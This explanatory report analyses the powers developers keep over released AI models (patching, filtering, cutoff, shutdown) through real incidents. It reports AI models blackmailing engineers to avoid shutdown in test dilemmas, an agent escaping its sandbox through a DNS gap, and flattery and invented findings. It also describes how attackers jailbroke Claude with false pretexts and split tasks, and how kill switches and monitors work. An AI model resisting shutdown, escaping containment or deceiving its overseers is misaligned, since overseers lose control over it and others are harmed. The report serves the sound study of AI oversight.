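# Developer control over deployed AI: safety asset or power hazard?

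## What can a developer still do to an AI model after releasing it?

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is a very large file of numbers, plus the software that runs it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and usually release them by letting people send requests and receive answers over the internet. The file stays on computers the company owns or rents, so the company can still change the model or stop serving it after millions of people have begun to use it.

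Developer control consists of four powers that a developer keeps over a model after release. Patching changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards to correct a fault. Content filtering blocks certain requests or answers. User cutoff ends or limits access for one person, customer or country. Global shutdown withdraws a model from all users at once, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Recall is any step that takes a released version out of use, either by replacing it or by shutting it down.

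Safety researchers value these powers because testing before release misses things. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the range of possible uses is too wide to test, some harms appear only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and outsiders keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Testing has since become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. Critics object that the same four powers let a private company censor, punish or abandon people who have come to depend on it.

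### Keeping the file and lending the tool

A model's weights are the numbers, stored in a file, that hold what it learned in training. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, which is the usual way to add or remove a behavior. Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that come with their training data and code. The boundary on that scale that matters most for developer control is the point at which the public can download the weights. Zhang (2026) marks it in red in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

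The best-known argument for stopping short of that point comes from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. Shevlane observed that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing its insides. Under structured access, a developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could strip medical text from the training data, which is crude. It could also vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way, but vetting works only while the developer controls access to the weights.

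Developers who publish a model can't reliably control its use by holding part of it back. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane pointed out that the chatbot could not talk without this code, but users who found a replacement online had the complete system. Developers also can't take back information they have released if they later learn that it is more dangerous than it looked, and the people who receive it may pass it on. OpenAI instead served GPT-3, an early language model, over the internet. It allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also watch for violations and block the violators.

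O'Brien and colleagues based an incident response plan on this way of releasing models. They listed twenty "deployment corrections" in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. These groups can be sorted into the four powers. Rate limits are a partial form of user cutoff. Restrictions on capabilities are patches or filters, depending on how the developer makes them. A ban on a use is a rule that the developer has to enforce with a filter or a cutoff.

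O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a routine from cybersecurity for correcting released models. Its stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation, the stage that a company in a hurry would skip, includes deciding who has the authority to act, which events should trigger action, and what customers will use if the model becomes unavailable. They also told developers to write the corrections into their contracts so that customers could not treat one as a breach. The scheme covers only models whose access the developer or another upstream party still controls. They called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

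### The four powers compared

The speeds in this table are rough. They assume the developer has its tools ready, and they exclude the time needed to notice the fault and agree on a response.

| | Patching | Content filtering | User cutoff | Global shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, the standing instructions or the safeguards | What the model refuses, or what a separate checker blocks | Permissions on an account, a customer or a region; the model stays the same | The service stops passing requests to the model |
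| Speed | Minutes to hours for new instructions or a return to an older version; weeks for retraining | Minutes for a simple block; days or more for a new checker | Minutes | Minutes, though customers need far longer to adjust |
| Who feels it | Everyone on that version | Everyone whose request resembles the blocked material | Anything from one account to a whole country | Everyone |
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, if it kept the earlier version | Yes | Yes, but the user's lost time is gone | Yes, unless it destroyed the weights |
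| Fault it suits | A flaw in the model's general behavior | A known kind of dangerous content | A known abuser | A fault that nobody can isolate or repair in time |
| Abuse it permits | Quiet changes to what the model tells people | Suppression of lawful subjects | Punishing a critic, a rival or a government | Threatening or abandoning all who depend on the model |

A developer can patch a released model at several depths. Further training goes deepest because it alters the model's weights. A shallower patch edits the system prompt, the standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and a third kind changes only the checks around the model. Sometimes the quickest repair is to restore an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o,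 then a model behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. The episode counts in favor of patching, but an update had also caused the fault. The update channel, meaning the people, software and permissions through which changes reach a deployed model, can deliver bad changes as easily as good ones, and O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that small updates may go out without the testing that a new model gets.

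Patching is also the power that users are least able to see. A user who notices that answers on a subject have changed cannot inspect the model to find out why. A company could make a model favor the company's products or avoid an awkward political topic, then describe the change as an improvement or not disclose it at all.

Content filtering overlaps with patching. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, or they can have a classifier (a separate program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) check requests and answers. A developer who tightens either kind of filter after release is patching. Filtering still needs separate treatment because it raises the question of what the model should refuse to discuss, while the questions about patching are who may change the model and whether they must tell anyone. O'Brien and colleagues had in mind filters for code that looks like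 malware and for the genetic sequences of viruses, which few people would defend as free expression, but the same kinds of filter can block any other subject that a company or government chooses.

Filters leave a model's ability to produce dangerous answers in place. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the usual training from human feedback steers a model away from such answers without removing the knowledge behind them. That is why people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A filter strict enough to stop someone making a toxin will also block some toxicologists doing legitimate work.

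User cutoff restricts who can use a model without changing the model itself. Developers can keep a blocklist of people they refuse to serve or an allowlist of people they trust. An allowlist is useful in emergencies because it lets a developer suspend public access while hospitals or power companies keep theirs. The main difficulty is identifying the right people. A paying customer has an account and a name, but many people reach a model through another company's app, and the developer may know nothing about them. To stop one such person, the developer may have to rely on the app's owner or cut off the app for everyone who uses it.

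A developer can respond to misuse by limiting how much people use a model, without cutting them off completely. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on user requests, which turns out to be what people needed to run the model continuously as an agent, a program that pursues a task step by step by itself. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist, spends several months finding the culprits and adding restrictions, and then raises the limit again.

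Global shutdown is the most disruptive power a developer has over a released model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguished between pulling a model from the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and forbidding redeployment until independent reviewers approve. The developer can reverse all of these except destruction. As early examples, they cited Microsoft, which pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta, which pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Both models were so new that hardly anyone depended on them, which limits what we can learn from them about withdrawing a model that businesses have built into their products. A shutdown can do more harm the longer a model has been in service, because more customers come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues feared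 that this reliance would make companies less willing to pull models, and that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths.

### Hosted, customer-installed and open-weight models

A developer has all four powers over a hosted model, one that users reach over a network while the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights. Some hosted services let customers train a private variant through the developer's interface, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who stripped the safeguards from a closed model that way. The developer can still detect and withdraw such a variant. If a cloud partner runs the model on its own machines, however, the developer's decision takes effect only when the partner carries it out, so O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to take particular care wherever a partner has access to the weights.

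A customer-installed model runs inside the customer's own computing environment, under a contract, and the public cannot download it. Customers want this when they handle secrets or cannot rely on a connection; Shevlane's example was the self-driving car. The most revealing case so far is the US military's use of Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) described its Claude models as extensively deployed across the US Department of War, including on classified networks. The company and the Pentagon then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the lawsuit that followed, the company had to state what control it had left. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that the company told a federal appeals court in April that after deployment it cannot see how the model is used and has no technical means of controlling it and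 no kill switch. The company also told the court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a news report from March, Ramasamy had already written on the company's behalf that its staff cannot log in to a military system to alter or disable the model, and that it can supply updates only with the government's approval.

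Anthropic had an interest in describing itself as powerless, since the government argued that the company might switch Claude off or push a harmful update during a war. Its account is still plausible for a classified network, where outsiders have no connection through which to send commands. By that account, the developer keeps only one of the four powers and needs the customer's consent to use it. It can offer a patch, which the customer can choose to install. The refusals the model learned in training remain because they are part of its weights. External filters work as long as the customer leaves them on.

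Other installations could leave the developer with more control. Shevlane described license keys that expire, which would give the developer back a slow way to cut off users, and weights that work only with a secret key stored on protected hardware. Shevlane thought both were less secure than hosting, and neither lets the developer watch what users do. Which powers the developer keeps in this middle case depends on what the two sides built and signed beforehand.

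Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Recent papers almost all agree that a developer who releases a model this way gives up the controls a host would have. Toh and Jain list these as monitoring use, limiting rates, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model, and observe that the developer loses all of them for each copy someone downloads. Casper and colleagues contrast the reversal of GPT-4o with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published with open weights and which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI had found an equally serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

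Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same judgment in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. They value open weights for allowing independent scrutiny and reducing dependence on a few suppliers. They also went through an existing set of safety procedures and marked the ones that assume the developer can control access, monitor use or roll back a release. These included checks on users' identity, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where a model runs.

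What remains after release is weaker than each of the four powers but is more than nothing:

- Patching becomes publishing. The developer can put out a corrected version, and Tse and colleagues stress that it works only where people choose to adopt it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) approaches this from the side of an organization that has downloaded a model. It can keep using and improving its copy whatever the developer does next, although without the original training data and methods some repairs are out of its reach.
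- Content filtering survives only as trained refusals, since users can trivially switch off an external filter. Refusals do not last long against someone determined. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That model dates from 2023, and Tse and colleagues expect retraining the largest current models to take serious money and skill. But one capable group can do the work and pass the result to everybody else.
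- User cutoff and global shutdown disappear for copies that people already have. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers and a poor one for motivated people.

Developers of open models have responded by doing more before release. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last, in August 2026. Until then, it had the same powers as any other host. It can keep those powers over the copies it serves itself, but a user it turns away can now download the model.

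A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added later. Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to work well for whole fields of technical knowledge, but that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also requires developers to anticipate the fault, while a recall is meant to deal with faults that nobody anticipated.

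### Corrigibility is something else

Writing on AI safety also uses a related term, corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They worried that a system pursuing goals would have a reason to resist being switched off or having its goals rewritten, because it would then usually achieve less of what it was after. Its designers would have to find a way to remove that reason. Besides tolerating shutdown, a corrigible system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and should repair its safety mechanisms or at least report when they break. Nayebi (2026) restates these conditions, putting willing shutdown at the press of a button first.

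Corrigibility is a disposition of the AI system, while developer control comes from outside it, through servers, accounts, contracts and possession of the weights. Either can exist without the other. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. No real shutdown was at stake, but the models behaved incorrigibly while their developers were still fully able to switch them off. Conversely, an open-weight model can be perfectly willing to accept correction from a developer that has no access to the copies people are running. It will accept correction just as willingly from a stranger who downloaded it and wants to remove its safeguards.

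Definitions of corrigibility can leave open who is authorized to change a model. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a system that does not resist "authorized parties", and *Corrigibility Transformation*, a technical paper from 2026, describes changes that arrive through designated channels, but neither specifies who is authorized. In practice, this depends on how the model is deployed. The authorized party is the host for a hosted model, chiefly the customer for an installed one, and whoever is using it for an open one. Developers can also try to write an answer into the model. In *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the company asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, and says that this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.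 The constitution is for mainline models on general release, and Anthropic also has specialized models that do not fully fit it.

### One fault, four remedies

Suppose a few dozen of a hosted model's several million users find a wording that gets it to help them fix mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. The developer detects the conversations through its monitoring.

The developer starts by cutting off users, because this is fast and affects very few people. It closes the accounts within the hour, and if two of them belonged to vaccine researchers, it can restore those after a check. But the prompt wording still works for anyone who learns it, and banned users can return under other names.

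So the developer adds a content filter for that kind of laboratory advice. The filter protects against users nobody has identified yet, but it also blocks some ordinary questions about viruses from students and scientists. Some attackers will get through by disguising their requests in code or in another language. Meanwhile, the developer works on a patch. If the previous version of the model did not have the fault, the developer can quickly go back to it but loses the new version's improvements. If the older model has the fault too, the developer must retrain the model and test the result. Retraining slightly changes the model for millions of people who never asked about viruses, and it may cause other faults that the tests miss.

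O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer is justified in shutting down a model for everyone because of a few dozen wrongdoers, though in most such cases this would be absurd. People use a rival company's leaked model to produce new attacks on a hosted model's filters faster than its developer can block them, and they obtain answers that include a method for making rabies airborne. The developer considers keeping trusted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and restores it once the repair has passed testing. The shutdown is justified because narrower measures failed, and the number of wrongdoers hardly matters.

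If the same fault is in a model that a customer runs on its own servers, the developer never sees the conversations. It may hear of the fault from another customer, and then it can send a warning and a patch and wait for customers to install it. If the weights are open, the developer can publish a corrected model and ask hosting platforms to take down the old one. Careful users will switch, but the few dozen who want help with the virus will keep the old version because it gives them that help. A voluntary patch can do a lot to prevent accidents but very little to prevent misuse, meaning harm that a person does with a model on purpose.

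### Accepting some powers and refusing others

A developer's powers over a released model differ in how precisely the developer can target them and how easily users can see them being used. Someone concerned about one kind of abuse can reasonably object to one power and welcome another, though people often argue about developer control as if it were a single power.

Someone who mainly fears coercion should scrutinize user cutoff most closely, because it lets a company target one person or country without affecting anyone else. Global shutdown may worry them less. It would hurt the developer's friends and income as well as its opponents, so it is a poor tool for favoritism, though still frightening if customers have no alternative. Someone who mainly fears propaganda would rank these powers differently, because users can at least see that their accounts have been closed, while a patch that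 changes how a model discusses an election might never be discovered. That person could support cutoffs for proven abusers and insist that developers announce every patch.

Buyers may want a developer to have some of these powers but not others. A hospital that has tested one version of a model for reading patient notes may want the developer to filter dangerous content and expel abusers, but refuse any patch it has not had time to test. It also has good reason to fear a global shutdown, even one that makes the public safer. The Pentagon's arrangement, as Anthropic described it in court, limits the developer further, because the Pentagon accepts only patches it has approved and the developer has no way to cut it off.

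## How well have developers used this control so far?

The safety argument for developer control assumes that a developer will notice a fault, decide to correct it and choose a remedy that works. Critics doubt that companies will do any of this reliably.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to time four incidents, at least in part.

| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | Time from noticing to correction | What remained |
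|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | About three days from the start of the rollout | Hours for new instructions, about two days for the full rollback | A model that still had a reputation for pleasing people |
| ChatGPT account of the later Tumbler Ridge attacker, June 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI banned the account the same month | A second account, and no report to the police |
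| Espionage with Anthropic's Claude, September 2025 | Unknown | Up to ten days, account by account | Stolen data, and access that the attackers had passed on |
| OpenAI research agent that reached the internet, September 2026 | 15 minutes or less | About two and a half hours | OpenAI closed the gap during an 11-day pause |

The table leaves out OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, because the company was replacing an old product and had no fault to correct. The removal is still relevant to the objection, because customers got the decision reversed.

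### Not noticing

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding assistant, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

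Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Anthropic's systems detected the campaign only after this activity had gone on for some time.

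Anthropic gave no date for the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. After detecting them, the company spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organizations and working with the authorities. Ten days is quick for an investigation but slow compared with the attack. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, create a hidden account for later use, and download and sort the contents. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on this, mostly reviewing and approving.

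After the bans, the attackers still had what they had copied, and Anthropic saw signs that they had handed their access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Claude's errors were one thing that held the attackers back. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The episode still counts partly in favor of developer control. Anthropic was able to find the attackers and close their accounts because their requests passed through its servers, which would not have happened with a downloaded open-weight model. Anthropic also used what it learned to improve its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect them earlier. This is the company's own account of its performance, and without a start date nobody can judge how long it took to notice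 the attack, which matters most here.

### Noticing and going ahead

OpenAI itself caused the flattery in its GPT-4o update, and some of its staff had sensed a problem before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery to training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model toward those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

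Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, tried it on a small group of users, and had experienced employees talk to it. The test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The trial users seemed to like the new version, but the trial was unlikely to expose the flattery because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it. Some employees said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

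OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease among its testers. It released the update, and a week later it said this had been the wrong decision. The testers' warning was weak, so OpenAI's failure was partly in not noticing the problem and partly in not acting on it. But the company did know that testers with long experience of its models had doubts, and it gave more weight to users' approval.

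The correction itself went fairly well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement.

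This fault was easier to correct than many would be, because OpenAI could restore the earlier version and users could see the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. A less obvious fault could have lasted much longer, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

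OpenAI promised afterward to add tests for flattery, to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

### Acting without effect

The GPT-4o version OpenAI restored was more balanced, but the model kept its reputation for pleasing people, and some users had become attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched the model's successor, GPT-5, in August 2025. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got the model back.

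OpenAI (2026) explained that these customers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and had wanted more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after the first attempt. This time it gave 15 days' notice, and it had already built some of what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that could still be a few hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so the recall was incomplete.

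OpenAI had not called GPT-4o dangerous in August, so it had little reason not to give in to its customers. A company that believed a model was helping people make weapons would have a much stronger reason to refuse. But it would face the same pressure from customers, and it could not wait six months for them to gradually stop using the model. O'Brien and colleagues had worried that businesses' reliance on a model would make developers reluctant to withdraw it. The GPT-4o protest shows that personal attachment can have the same effect. The trait people were attached to was close to the one OpenAI had tried to correct in April.

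Cutting off a user can also fail to prevent harm. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the worst known example in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in that case, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning".

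On February 10, 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of them, five children and a teacher, died at a school, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 25 more people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for catching returning banned users had missed.

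OpenAI noticed the danger in June 2025 and enforced its rules by banning the account. The ban did not deal with a person who might be planning violence and did not need ChatGPT to carry it out. None of the four powers can do that. Calling the police might have, so this is also a case of a developer noticing a danger and not acting on it. Nobody knows whether a police visit that summer would have prevented a shooting the following February.

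O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI has loosened its reporting criteria to cover users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed a target, a weapon or a date with the chatbot. It started revising the criteria some months before the letter, but O'Leary did not mention rechecking accounts it had already banned. Rechecking them would have been an easy way to find people whom the old criteria had missed.

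### OpenAI's 35-second stop

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI quickly detected a misbehaving agent but was slow to stop it. The agent was working on a training task when it got out of its closed environment through a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to company timings in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

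This was too slow by OpenAI's own standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule requiring the company to halt a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and blocked the route in two independent places.

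In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop such jobs, using a central system that tracks the jobs in which its researchers run models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works. The monitoring software sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

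Researchers do not have to build a stop button into each program, because the check happens where the model runs. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. This makes it harder for an agent to escape a halt by attacking the system that orders it, but a fault in Control Room can also stop a great deal of legitimate research. On a public service, the same design would cut off every customer whenever the stop system failed.

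The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. With such a system in September, OpenAI could have ended the job less than 20 minutes after the agent first misbehaved, if the reviewer had decided immediately.

Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, treats research, use by OpenAI staff and public release as separate stages with different safeguards. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's public models run on a more centralized system with its own arrangements for takedowns and emergencies. So the 35-second figure does not measure how fast OpenAI could recall a released model. In a recall, deciding to leave millions of customers without a service would probably be harder than stopping the output.

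For released models, OpenAI relies more on investigating misuse after it happens. 日本時事新聞 describes AI agents and human reviewers who search for people using its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons and who can combine evidence from several accounts. Combining evidence could help identify banned users who return under another name and attackers who spread their work over many accounts.

### What publicized cases leave out

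These cases show how developers fail but not how often. All of them involve OpenAI or Anthropic, two American companies that publish more about their mistakes than the law has usually required. Undetected misuse is missing, and it may be the largest category. Successes are mostly missing too, because a ban that prevents a murder does not make the news. People whom a company cut off by mistake also rarely attract attention. OpenAI has so many users that even an excellent system would miss some terrible cases, so a few examples are not enough to judge how good its system is.

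Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Disclosure of this kind is better than silence, but it makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because a developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them will seem more careless than a rival that does neither.

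The GPT-4o case became public because users saw the flattery, and the Tumbler Ridge case because reporters learned of the banned account after the shooting. If OpenAI had withdrawn the April update after a day, before many people complained, the withdrawal might have looked like routine maintenance.

### Commercial, reputational and legal pressure

A company that earns money from a model has reasons to leave it running. OpenAI released the April update because users liked it, and it brought GPT-4o back in August because paying customers demanded it. Monitoring is also expensive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded checks on its internal research use roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers, so it has a continuing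 reason to spend less on the checks.

Commercial pressure doesn't always win. In September, OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its most capable models. Commercial pressure can also favor action. Once users began to mock and fear the flattering version of GPT-4o, keeping it would have been bad for business, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August, customers who complained wanted a model back, and OpenAI restored it even faster.

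Legal pressure was strongest after Tumbler Ridge. Solomon called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says*, 2026), and the federal government threatened legislation unless the company made changes, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Two days after meeting the ministers, O'Leary sent the letter committing OpenAI to changes that included a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

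The government's threat quickly produced promises, but they came eight months after OpenAI's reviewers decided, in June 2025, not to call the police. At the time, no minister or journalist knew that the account existed. Outsiders can't press a company about a harm until they learn of it, so reputation and law can do less about faults that only the developer can see. A milder version of the April update that flattered people enough to keep them coming back, but not enough to make the news, might have escaped all these pressures.

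Strong pressure can also make a company use its powers too freely. With looser criteria, OpenAI will probably report more harmless people to the police for writing fiction or venting their anger. O'Leary acknowledged the conflict with users' privacy and promised regular reviews of the thresholds at which the automated system flags possible violence. The letter included no figure for how many mistaken reports OpenAI would accept.

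## Does the ability to recall a model matter only for misuse, or also for misaligned AI?

A developer may want to recall a model because people are misusing it or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese emergency guidance and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies each address both the use of AI to build weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. The argument for recall is simple for misuse, but for misaligned AI it depends on whether the developer can spot the fault and is still able and willing to act on it.

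### Two arguments for recall

Someone who uses a hosted model to write malware has to send every request to the developer's servers. If the developer withdraws the model, that person loses access immediately, and no jailbreak can restore it. But they can try another company's model or an open-weight one. Recall is therefore most useful against misuse when the model can do something dangerous that no other available model can.

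The wider argument rests on the fact that all copies of a hosted model run on the same weights. If training gave the model a tendency to cheat on difficult tasks, both the copy that checks a bank's accounts and the copy that writes a hospital's software have it. A developer that catches one copy cheating therefore learns something about all of them. A shared fault is dangerous because it can appear in thousands of places at once, but the developer can correct every copy by replacing the model on its servers, without finding out which users are affected. Unlike misuse, misalignment also involves no wrongdoer who will switch to another company's model after a recall.

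### A simple model of what recall averts

A short formula helps to compare the two arguments:

Share of harm averted = d × a × r × (1 − s)

Here d is the chance that the developer detects the problem, a is the chance that it then acts in time, r is the share of copies that its action reaches, and s is the share of harm that moves to a substitute, such as a rival's model. The numbers in the cases below are guesses that show how the formula behaves.

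| Illustrative case | d | a | r | 1 − s | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Visible alignment fault in a hosted model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Hidden alignment fault in a hosted model | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Visible alignment fault in an open-weight model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 |

Recall averts a larger share of the harm from the visible alignment fault than from misuse only because half of the misuse moves to other models. If less than about a quarter of it moved, recall would avert a larger share of the harm from misuse. Recall averts by far the smallest share of harm from the hidden fault, and a faster shutdown would barely help. Even if the developer were certain to act in time, that share would rise only from 0.04 to 0.05, while doubling the chance of detection would double it.

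The formula gives only shares of harm, so it can't compare 4% of a catastrophe with 27% of a wave of fraud. It ignores false alarms and the harm that a shutdown causes. It treats the four quantities as independent, although a model that deceives its developer could lower the chances of both detection and action. Setting s to zero for a misaligned model is also optimistic, because customers will move to a replacement, and one that the developer trained in much the same way may have the same fault.

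### Noticing the fault and deciding to stop

A developer who doesn't know about a model's fault has no reason to recall the model. It is uncertain how well current models could hide a fault. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that would make AI systems hard to control. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", a label for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Several experiments had produced deceptive behavior, but under artificial conditions, and the models might have been following patterns in their prompts. The researchers rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible".

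Their review covers models available up to mid-2025. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, newer agents studied their test in detail.

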